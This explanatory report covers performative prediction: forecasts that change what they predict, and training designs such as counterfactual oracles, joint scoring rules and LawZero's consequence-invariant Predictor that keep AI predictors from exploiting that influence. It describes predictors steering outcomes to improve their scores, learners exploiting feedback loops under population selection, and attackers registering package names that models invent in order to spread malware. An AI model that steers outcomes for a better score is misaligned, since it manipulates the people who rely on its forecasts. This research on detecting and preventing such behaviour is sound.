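| Fitted to the old data | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.188 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.183 |

Repeated retraining moves the bank's predicted default risk from 0.70 to 0.74, then 0.748, and soon 0.75. This stable model is accurate, while the optimal model overstates the risk by almost seven points and causes more defaults. The optimal model still has a lower error because more likely defaults are easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a single probability forecast is performatively stable under a strictly proper scoring rule exactly when it is a fixed point. The newspaper's published forecast of 0.973 is performatively optimal.

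Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how much the loss's gradient changes when the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error and a single number, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that the slope of the reaction stays below 1. The loan example meets this condition, with a slope of 0.2. The example of the newspaper and the bank does not, because its slope exceeds 1 for forecasts between 0.30 and about 0.77. Retraining still converges in that example, but the starting forecast determines which stable forecast it reaches.

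In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues proved that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game, a problem for which computer scientists expect no efficient method. The difficulty comes from models with many parameters. If the forecast is a single number about one bank, a forecaster who could test the public's reaction to any forecast could approach a fixed point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

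Farina and Perdomo avoid the obstacle by letting the forecaster randomise. They consider no-regret learning methods, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight on the same data. A random mixture of the models such a method produces is stable for any reaction, including one that jumps. Stability in this sense is much weaker than accuracy. With the government's rescue threshold at 0.5, a forecaster could publish 0.49 for half the banks and 0.50 for the rest. Then 80% of the first group would fail and 20% of the second. Half of the banks would fail overall, and no constant forecast would have fitted these outcomes much better, but each forecast would be wrong by about 30 percentage points.

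Each step of such a method requires a new release, which changes the world again. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, greatly reduced the number of releases needed for a very accurate result. That number now grows roughly with the number of parameters times the logarithm of the required precision, which they show is close to the minimum. Their guarantee assumes a convex loss, which deep neural networks generally lack. They also prove that when εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the models in the mixture yields one stable model, so the forecaster need not randomise.

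A correct forecast can also have the largest error of any forecast available. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a forecaster can always find randomised predictions that match outcomes on average within the groups examined by a chosen set of tests, however the public reacts. He also proved that such predictions may have the largest possible error. Suppose a forecast above 0.5 makes a bank run certain, one below 0.5 prevents it, and exactly 0.5 gives it an even chance. The forecast 0.5 is then correct, but its expected squared error of 0.25 is higher than that of any other forecast. Publishing 0 would prevent the run and publishing 1 would cause it, so either forecast would have zero error.

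A model whose predictions influence people is also harder to test on a small group first. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that affect the people in the sample, the wider population or both. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions and the population negates them. If a newspaper tested its forecasts on a few subscribers who followed them, the forecasts would look accurate even if other readers later did the opposite.

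### Self-fulfilling, accurate and chosen answers

An answer is accurate if the event has the stated probability after the answer's release. It is self-fulfilling if the release made it accurate, meaning the event would otherwise have had a different probability. Whether a forecaster chose an answer so that it would be fulfilled depends on how the forecaster arrived at it. The newspaper's figures and a rain forecast show that an answer can have some of these properties without the others.

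| Released answer | Accurate? | Did the release change the probability? | Chosen for its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound forecast of rain | Yes | No | No |
| 0.9, reached by retraining from 0.61 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.973, chosen for the best log score | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1, chosen to keep the bank safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, nine in ten of the banks suffer a run, as the newspaper predicted. The same outcomes could follow a forecast that had no influence, so the outcomes alone cannot show whether this one did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never contradict its predictions. The newspaper's records would not show that a forecast of 0.1 would have been just as accurate and would have spared most of the banks.

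An experiment could distinguish the second row from the third by changing how people react to a figure that the newspaper is not publishing. Suppose the government promises to guarantee all deposits whenever the published probability is 0.03 or less, and the guarantee would cut the chance of a run to 0.001. The forecaster that maximises its score would switch from publishing 0.973 to publishing 0.001. That forecast would be accurate and self-fulfilling, and the forecaster would have chosen it for its effect, which is harmless in this case. The retrained forecaster would continue to publish 0.9, because it has data only on what happens after a forecast of 0.9.

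Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an AI system trained in the second way could be safer. Its training holds the outcome fixed while adjusting the report, so training never compares the outcomes that different reports would cause. The fixed point it reaches then depends on accidents such as its starting value. In the newspaper's case, starting at 0.61 instead of 0.59 is enough to cause a run that nobody aimed for.

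## How hypotheses shown to people affect the world

The reaction function for the newspaper's bank leaves out how a forecast causes a run. A forecast affects the outcome only if someone sees it, believes it or at least finds it useful, and can act on it, and if the outcome responds to what they do. The same is true of a hypothesis in words, such as "the bank is hiding losses on property loans", which a user of the Scientist AI might read next to the final probability.

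The philosopher Mertens (2024) describes a similar chain in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*. People treat a prediction as credible and use it, that use affects the system the prediction concerns, and the prediction comes true as a result. A prediction can also have a large effect without coming true. In one of Mertens's examples, a genetic test shows a raised risk of breast cancer, and the patient has both breasts removed, which prevents the predicted cancer.

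In a bank run, many people act on the same prediction, and no single withdrawal is enough to close the bank. Suppose 10,000 depositors read the hypothesis about hidden losses, a fifth of them believe it, and half of those can withdraw their savings before the weekend. The bank survives these 1,000 withdrawals if it has enough cash for 2,000, but not if it has enough for only 800. Some people may believe the hypothesis only because others do, which Mertens calls herd credibility.

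A feedback loop requires a fifth link, in which the result returns to the system, but a hypothesis can affect the world without it. If a published hypothesis causes a bank to fail, the failure is an effect even if no one adds it to the system's next dataset. If someone does add it, the system's later answers will partly reflect what its earlier ones caused.

### What action can and cannot make true

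Depositors who are told that a bank will fail this month can make the prediction true by withdrawing their money. Showing biologists the hypothesis that a certain gene controls the growth of a tumour can't affect whether it is true, but it can change which experiments they run, and therefore which data exist a year later.

Those data can mislead even if every laboratory is honest. In a made-up case, the gene has no influence on growth, and each experiment has a 5% chance of a false positive. A single laboratory testing the gene will probably find nothing. If 20 laboratories test it because an AI system suggested it, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a positive result, and journals may publish that result but not the negative ones. Training data drawn from the journals would then include evidence for the hypothesis but none about the genes that nobody tested. A model can correct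 for this with Bayes' rule, but only if it accounts for the unpublished experiments.

A hypothesis can also affect events other than the one it describes. If the hypothesis is that a bank hid losses last year, publishing it cannot change whether the bank did so, but publishing it can still frighten depositors and cause a sound bank to close. An explanation entirely about the past may therefore have as much effect as a forecast.

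The wording of some statements determines whether action can make them true. Mertens describes a patient who has a hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach bulges through the diaphragm, and takes a sugar pill. "This pill will make the patient better" may come true because the symptoms no longer bother the patient, even though the hernia is still there. A prediction that the hernia itself will disappear leaves much less room for interpretation.

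### A feature that ChatGPT invented

People can make some false statements true by building what they describe. *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025) gives an example from Soundslice, a website for practising music. Soundslice has a scanner that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play and edit. In 2025, the scanner's error logs began to fill with screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing ASCII tablature, a basic guitar notation typed in ordinary characters, which Soundslice had never supported. After weeks, Holovaty tried ChatGPT and found that it was telling people to create a Soundslice account, import tablature and listen to it. The company considered putting up disclaimers, but decided to build an importer and tell users about it.

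All four links held, but not all in the same people. The users saw the claim and believed it, but only Holovaty's team could add a feature to the site, and the team knew the claim was false. The team responded to the steady stream of new users who believed it, and Holovaty wrote that "our hand was forced in a weird way".

Nothing in this account suggests that ChatGPT's answer was selected to get the feature built. The model made a mistake about a website, and it would presumably have made the same mistake if the company had chosen the disclaimers. Holovaty does not report that information about the new feature reached the model, but it easily could. A later model given text about Soundslice will have good evidence that the importer exists, and anyone who checks the old answer will find that it now works.

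### Invented package names

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that anyone can upload to a public registry. The largest registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and a single command installs a package by name. Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in *We Have a Package for You!*. They had 16 models produce 576,000 code samples, which led to 2.23 million package recommendations. Of these, 19.7% were for packages that did not exist, and they included 205,474 different invented names. The average rate of invented packages was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones.

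Trying to install an invented package normally produces an error message, because the package doesn't exist. But an attacker can register the name and upload malicious code under it, and the next programmer who follows the same recommendation will install that code. The attack works best if the model keeps inventing the same name. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%.

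Once the attacker registers the name, the package exists, but it does not necessarily do what the programmer needs. The simplest defence, looking the name up in the registry, then no longer works.

Programmers do install such packages. According to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Bar Lanyado published a harmless package called huggingface-cli, a name several models had recommended, and recorded 30,000 downloads in three months. Models may not have caused all of these downloads, since the correct name, huggingface[cli], differs only in punctuation and people could have made the mistake on their own.

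The reader can also be a program. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes react-codeshift, a package name that a language model had apparently blended from two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen traced the name to a batch of 47 generated instruction files for AI agents, which someone had uploaded in October 2025. By the time Eriksen registered the name in January 2026, copies had spread it to 237 code repositories, so one model's error had become part of other models' input. After the first day, Eriksen's empty package had between one and four downloads a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the instructions. That is only a dozen downloads in five days, so the evidence that agents acted on the name is much weaker than the evidence that it spread.

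Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package mentions were invented. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so someone who registered one of them could reach the customers of several AI companies. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found much higher rates in eight other models, some of them very small. They invented 24.7% of their Python packages, or 11.5% when a program first retrieved relevant information for them.

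Churilov also found that within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or roughly 1%. At least one registration carried malware, while researchers may have made others to keep attackers out. Churilov's list of the names that all five models invent was accidentally public during those months, which allowed a test of whether seeing a name leads people to register it. People registered one of the 104 listed names and 24 of the 2,178 others, almost the same rate. But the test could have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%. Most invented names apparently have no further effect because nobody registers them.

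Churilov suggests that the models pick up wrong names from shared training data and overextend naming conventions. They do not invent names in order to help attackers. An attacker then searches the outputs and selects names that programmers are likely to install. If programmers became more careful, the attacker would choose differently, but the models would continue to produce the same names.

Malicious packages could also affect how models are trained. One method trains models to stop inventing packages by checking each name against the registry. A name that an attacker has already registered would pass the check, so the training would treat the malicious package as a valid recommendation.

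### Harm from an accurate prognosis

Released output can be accurate and still do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because the treatment has side effects. It trains a model on past records to predict who will survive for six months, then treats only patients with a good predicted chance. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the model gives them a low chance of survival. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit most.

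The table adds made-up numbers. The hospital used to treat everyone, and now it treats only patients whose forecast is above 0.5.

| Patients | Forecast survival | Survivors when all were treated | Survivors under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with slow-growing tumours | 0.60 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 with fast-growing tumours | 0.40 | 40 | 20 |
| All 200 | | 100 | 80 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model has improved by a common measure, AUC, which rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the gap between the two groups has widened. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

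Checking calibration, which means comparing the forecasts with how often the event happens, would reveal the change, since 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours now survive instead of 40%. But hospitals cannot simply insist on good calibration, because van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model stays calibrated after a hospital starts to use it, either no patient's treatment has changed or the change made no difference. A hospital might also abandon a model that was saving lives, because when doctors give an effective treatment to the patients at highest risk, these patients do better than the model predicted and its AUC falls.

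Retraining would remove the warning that calibration gives. The forecast for fast-growing tumours would fall to 0.20 and stay there, because the hospital would keep withholding the treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar loop with ECMO, a form of life support that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, the refusal itself can lower their survival, and nobody notices if ECMO improves enough to help them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, but this would leave the model less to learn from.

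The harm is not visible in individual records either. If radiotherapy never shortens a life, then of the 80 patients with fast-growing tumours who die, 60 would have died anyway and 20 die because of how the hospital used the forecast. Mertens calls a prophecy transformative when it changes the outcome, as it did for these 20, and operative when it changes only how the same outcome comes about. Doctors cannot tell from a patient's file which of these happened, and because the prediction came true, they see no error to investigate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues instead recommend an experiment that gives some clinicians, chosen at random, access to the model and gives others none. The difference in their patients' survival measures the model's effect.

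Their result is a proof with simulations, not a report of harm to actual patients, and it assumes that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. The example is based on a real practice, in which doctors use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer to avoid aggressive treatment when they expect little benefit.

In the radiotherapy example, the first four links hold. Belief matters little once the hospital has written the threshold into its rules, since staff can follow the rule without having an opinion about the forecast. The forecast was not selected for its effect, because the model was trained on records from before it was used. But if the hospital later tried several models and kept the one with the highest AUC measured during use, it would favour the one that causes 20 additional deaths.

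*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) includes such outside pressures among the ways a predictor could come to exploit its own influence. Another way is by searching for the answer with the best expected score. In the paper's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. In one group of patients, 90% die without this care and 20% die with it. The best-scoring prediction for them is exactly 70%, which is just low enough to prevent the extra care and so leads to the most deaths. If the unit lowered its threshold to 60%, this predictor would lower its answer too, whereas the radiotherapy model's forecasts would stay the same if the hospital changed its rule.

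### What scientists choose to test

Most scientific hypotheses are like the one about the gene. Any influence an AI system's suggestions have comes through the experiments that scientists choose to run.

Many scientists ask AI for such suggestions. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics in an OpenAI programme that gives researchers access to ChatGPT. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), 68% of them had used it to explore or refine research ideas. In about 23% of the messages on this subject, the scientists asked ChatGPT to propose a research question. In 36% they asked it to improve an existing idea, and in 35% they supplied a specific question. These academics had signed up to use AI, so the figures probably overstate its use among scientists in general.

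It is unknown how many of the suggestions lead to experiments. The science reporter 许 (2026) writes in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* that Liao, a co-author of the study, called the number of AI-generated ideas that end up in papers an open question.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*. Of 637 scientists, about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. This suggests that for many of them, hypotheses now accumulate faster than laboratories can test them. It fits the study's other findings that AI speeds up computational work and the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and validation.

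The 41% is self-reported and does not measure influence on what scientists test. It also does not show where the hypotheses came from, since scientists who analyse their data faster may think of more hypotheses themselves. A longer backlog does not mean that laboratories now run different experiments, because the hypotheses in it have not been tested there yet, including any that an AI system suggested and a scientist found promising.

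A growing backlog of hypotheses gives more power to whoever ranks them. A laboratory that can run ten experiments a year can test half of a list of 20 hypotheses in that time, but only a tenth of a list of 100. Programs already do some of this ranking. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) cites Google's Co-Scientist, in which AI agents debate and rank biomedical hypotheses. The paper argues that the choice of what to pursue should reflect plausibility, cost and how much a result would reduce uncertainty.

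Ranking by the expected reduction in uncertainty, unlike ranking by plausibility alone, takes into account what an experiment would achieve, much as the chess classifier rates moves by how good they are for the player. If the laboratory then runs the top-ranked experiment, the program and the laboratory have together selected it for its effect. Here the designers want that selection in order to gain knowledge, but the ranking still determines which hypotheses get no data.

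There is some evidence that the range of ideas is narrowing. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses on novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true. Some hypotheses came from the scientists' own papers, and an AI system generated others from the same papers. The scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own, and the system rarely proposed a null hypothesis, which holds that an effect is absent. The study also found that ideas across 39 million papers became less varied after the release of ChatGPT. The timing suggests a link, but other things changed in science over the same years. Some scientists in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues also reported a shift towards safer questions.

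A system can narrow science in this way without aiming to. A model that learned from existing papers will tend to suggest ideas that resemble them, and scientists who prefer familiar ideas will pick those suggestions. If a company trained its model on which suggestions scientists liked, training would select suggestions for their effect on the reader. According to 智东西, OpenAI does not by default train on the data that scientists share through its programme, but the papers they publish can still reach later models as training data.

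## Training a predictor without feedback from its released answers

The newspaper's score-maximising forecaster published 0.973 because a frightened public is easier to predict. Training could produce this habit if the system's released answers change outcomes and are then scored against those outcomes. Answers that make the outcome easier to predict score better than answers that don't affect it, and training strengthens whatever produced the higher-scoring answers. If released answers are never scored against outcomes, a forecast may still frighten depositors, but the system cannot learn from training that frightening them improves its score.

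Ordinary gradient descent already removes part of this feedback, because it holds the outcome fixed while it adjusts the forecast. A model could still come to exploit its influence on the outcome. Hudson names two ways this could happen besides a search for the best-scoring answer and outside selection pressures. The model could be developed by methods that do not use gradients, or it could learn only from historical records and then generalize in a way that changes its behavior once its answers affect outcomes.

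### When selection finds the loop

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests of whether a training method leads a learner to exploit such a loop. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve the score, and "revealed" if the training method would lead a learner to adopt that behaviour.

In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1. A learner that predicts zero for both has an expected squared error of 2 per round. One that always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number has an error of about 1.25, because it can predict the first number perfectly.

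Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never did this. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel and the program regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. Gradient descent still adjusted each learner only to reduce its current error, and the measure of success stayed the same. With large populations and frequent selection, however, learners often came to influence the next round to their advantage, because those that happened to do so scored better and the program copied them.

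The same thing happened in a game where defecting earns a player half a point more in the current round but one point less in the next. The researchers set the learners to count only the current reward, so the learners should always have defected, but many cooperated with the outer loop running. This happened even with selection after every round. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to have a high score when selection happens.

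Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, can make a similar mistake without any outer loop. It settled on cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, although this required a specially chosen starting point.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment every round so that another learner benefits from its influence. In both tests this reduced the behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. But with only ten learners and selection after every round, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

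Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service, where recommendations changed both what users liked and how often they came back. With 20 learners and the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, but the audience and its interests also changed faster. At equal accuracy, the outer loop increased these changes only for learners that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that weaker learners could not exploit their influence on the audience. The researchers think swapping failed because the copies of the audience grew apart, so a good recommendation in one was poor in the next.

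These learners were tiny, and the researchers deliberately built the opportunity into each environment, so the results don't show how often large models would behave this way. They do show that changing how developers select models can reveal an incentive even when the score stays the same.

### Grading only the answers nobody read

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle to keep released answers from affecting the oracle's reward. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone, an event called an erasure. A program then waits for the outcome and grades the hidden answer. Otherwise, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

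The reward is I × S(F, o), where o is the answer, F is the quantity being predicted, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The best answer is therefore E(F | erasure), the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. The oracle's answer cannot change that value. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two copies of the world. The answer influences the actual world, but the reward depends only on the other copy, where nobody reads the answer.

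Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned between 0 and 25. When investors saw it, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. For a company that would earn 6 if the prediction stayed hidden, the trained network predicts 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. A published prediction of 10.5 would have been correct, but the network was trained only on profits earned when its predictions were hidden.

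A counterfactual oracle can therefore be wrong about the world its users live in, which is often what they want from a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions, such as a warning of a bank failure that prompts a rescue. The paper also describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so people can read every real answer.

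In the original design, grades are hard to get. If the system hides one answer in 100, it needs a million questions to collect 10,000 grades, and its users never see the 10,000 hidden answers. A question about next year's bank failures takes a year to grade. The program must also be able to measure the outcome. To grade an answer about whether a medical treatment works, someone must test the treatment even though nobody has read the answer.

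Feedback can also occur after an erasure. If the system hides its answer about a bank, the supervisor will be tempted to rephrase the question and ask again. People will read the second answer, which may influence the outcome used to grade the hidden one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure.

The design can fail when there are several oracles, even if nobody repeats a question. In a forum post signed Rubi and Johannes, Hudson and Johannes Treutlein imagine two companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its own answer but people read the other's. If one oracle's answer would not come true, the other predicts the result of publishing it, and the first must then account for that prediction. The predictions settle only at a fixed point,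 so the oracles may give the kind of self-fulfilling answer that the design was meant to avoid.

### Inferring an influence that training never rewarded

A developer could avoid the need for erasures by training only on historical records, which a new model's answers cannot have influenced. But for the same reason, the records have no examples of how the model should treat its own influence. It could learn to predict what will happen, including the effect of its answer, or what would happen if nobody read the answer, and both rules fit the records equally well. A capable model that has read about bank runs could work out that a high figure would cause one, even though training never rewarded it for publishing such a figure.

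Erasures have an advantage here because they let training distinguish the two rules. The oracle answers in circumstances where people would normally read its answer, but its grade comes from a case where nobody did, so an answer that allows for its own influence scores worse.

Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores any connection between its prediction and the world it predicts. They consider this ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training process that makes it more likely.

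Gradient descent might remove a tendency to steer before it became dangerous. A model that was still bad at steering would sometimes distort its answers during training, where this only makes them less accurate, and the update after each mistake would weaken the tendency. But a model that distorted its answers only when it predicted with high confidence that people would act on them would perform the same in training as one that never distorted them. Training would then favor neither model, and the result would depend on which rule neural networks learn more easily.

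### Competing predictors

Under Hudson's joint scoring rules, predictors can still influence decisions but don't benefit from doing so. The rules apply to conditional forecasts, such as how likely each of two methods is to save a bank if the supervisor tries it. In the earlier example, the methods work with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25, and a single forecaster gains by falsely rating the better one at 0.2 so that the supervisor tries the worse one.

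Hudson would have at least two predictors answer the question and give each one its own score minus the average score of the others. For each method, the supervisor considers only the most favourable forecast and then tries the method that looks best. Suppose predictors A and B both rate the worse method correctly at 0.25. With quadratic scores, the results depend on how they rate the better one:

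| A's rating of the better method | B's rating of the better method | Method tried | A's expected joint score | B's expected joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Better | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Worse | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | Better | +0.09 | −0.09 |

If both predictors lie, either can gain by telling the truth. A predictor gains nothing by steering the supervisor towards an easier question, because that question is just as easy for its rival.

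Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the supervisor takes the best action and every predictor is honest about it. Predictors have no reason to lie about the other actions, but they may also have no reason to be accurate about them unless the supervisor sometimes chooses at random. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum competition gives this guarantee. Hudson concludes that such an incentive for honesty is very unlikely to arise by accident.

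The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, and it covers only influence that passes through the supervisor's choice. If depositors read the forecasts too, a predictor could beat its rival by publishing a figure that the depositors then made true.

A similar problem arises when the options are too broad. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to choose, and the forecast influences what the professor orders there. The professor can avoid this by asking about specific meals. This means more options, but repeatedly halving the list would find the best of a thousand in about ten comparisons.

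Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training could adjust predictions based on how they affected the decision. Without competition, the model became most accurate about whichever action was chosen, because it steered the decision-maker towards actions with predictable outcomes. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving.

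In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Removing the gradient that ran through the decision reduced the steering. Competition between two differing predictions from the same model reduced it faster and further, possibly because it led the decision-maker to try a wider range of actions. The predictors were neural networks, as a Scientist AI's would be, but they were still predicting a toy world.

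### A fixed dataset and a stopped gradient

In LawZero's design, Bengio and colleagues fix the dataset before a training run begins and treat every answer the trained system might release as a future event, which cannot have caused any of the records. They train the Predictor to match the posterior given those records, without using erasures or rivals. If publishing a 59% forecast later causes a bank to fail, the failure does not change what the Predictor should have learned in that run.

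The Predictor still has to model its own influence, so its training includes do(...) queries about released answers. Bengio and colleagues want it to be able to forecast a bank run caused by its own answer, but they want its training to be unaffected by whether the run happens. They differ from Rubi and Johannes, who consider it ideal for a predictor to be blind to its influence.

They therefore forbid any signal that rewards, penalizes, ranks or selects a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, whether observed, predicted or desired. The rule covers the training objective, the updates and the choice of which saved version of the network to keep. When training simulates the effects of releasing an answer, no gradient may pass back through that answer to the Predictor.

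Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to build such an objective. One part of the loss trains the Predictor to explain past records. A second part trains it to forecast the future from those explanations, but treats them as constants, using an operation called a stop-gradient. Suppose the Predictor has inferred from court filings that a bank hid losses last year. If its forecast for the bank does not fit that conclusion, this second part of the loss can change the forecast but not the conclusion. Otherwise, the Predictor's account of the past could shift to suit a future outcome. Bengio and colleagues have not yet shown that this construction meets their formal definition of consequence invariance.

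### Shuffling the future

The formal definition expresses indifference to outcomes as a symmetry. Suppose a regulator will toss a fair coin, after the dataset is complete, to decide which of two identical banks to inspect. A shuffle swaps every possible future in which the coin lands heads with a matching future in which it lands tails, and leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged.

A Predictor Q is consequence-invariant if every such shuffle σ leaves its answers unchanged, so that Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx). It must therefore give heads and tails the same probability. A training objective is consequence-invariant if it gives a Predictor and its shuffled version the same loss. An objective that gave a lower loss to Predictors whose answers led to the first bank's inspection would not be consequence-invariant, because it would give the two versions different losses.

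The exact posterior always passes, since it depends only on the prior and the dataset, and the shuffles change neither. A useless Predictor that answers 0.5 to everything also passes, while a half-trained Predictor will almost certainly fail because its errors will not be symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues therefore require symmetry of the training process and its objective, not of every Predictor produced during training. They acknowledge that the property is hard to test from outside. The property also places no constraint on anything the past already determines, because no shuffle can change it.

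The main example is a random walk in which a marker starts at 0 on a line of whole numbers and moves one step up or down each round. The probability that it moves up equals the forecast the system has just released, limited to between 0.25 and 0.75. Any forecast in that range is therefore correct once released, so accuracy alone cannot determine which one the system should give.

The relevant shuffle swaps up and down. An invariant Predictor's forecasts of an upward step at opposite positions must add up to 1, so if it gives 0.7 at position 3, it must give 0.3 at position −3. The table applies this rule to five possible strategies.

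| Strategy | Forecast at −7 | At −3 | At 0 | At 3 | At 7 | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Towards 5 from everywhere | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | No |
| Towards 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Towards 5 or −5, whichever is nearer | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Away from 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Yes |

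The symmetry rules out steering towards 5 from every position, but Bengio and colleagues concede that it permits steering towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. A marker steered towards 0 spends about 78% of its time within one step of 0, whereas an unsteered marker is typically about ten steps away after 100 rounds.

The fourth strategy is also a concern. From position 3, the marker would usually drift to 5 and stay near it, much as if 5 were the only target. The rule requires only that the system would have steered towards −5 if the marker had been at −3.

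The last strategy resembles the newspaper's. Away from 0, it makes steps in both directions equally easier to predict, improving the expected log score from −0.69 to −0.56. An objective that rewarded the Predictor for making the walk predictable would also treat the two directions alike, so the mirror shuffle would not detect it. The plain-language rule against rewarding consequences forbids such an objective, so the design needs both requirements. Bengio and colleagues list the exact relationship between them as an open question.

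More symmetry gives more protection. In another example, the positions form a circle, and a random shift after training makes every starting point equally likely. An invariant Predictor cannot tell the positions apart, so it cannot steer towards any of them. In the real world, a healthy bank and a failed one are not interchangeable in this way, and the authors do not analyse how many useful symmetries exist there.

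### The safety bound

Even with a neutral objective, training might by chance produce a harmful Predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, with its guardrail in place, its answers raise the probability of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering. They group all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss.

Under the bound, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. With made-up numbers, if at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training increases the share at most a thousandfold, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines, so the strength of the conclusion depends on the case for both numbers being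 small.

The paper argues that the initial share is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In its example, a guardrail would have to wrongly approve 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users of a mental-health chatbot. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, and a neural network's errors often have a common cause. A guardrail that had learned to treat any calmly worded message as harmless could get all 10,000 wrong. The paper acknowledges that the share could be much larger if the harmful errors occurred together in ways that the training loss hardly penalized.

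Consequence invariance supports the other assumption. If training receives no signal about consequences, it doesn't directly select for dangerous Predictors. It could still select for them by accident, if some feature that helps a network fit the data also makes it underestimate harm.

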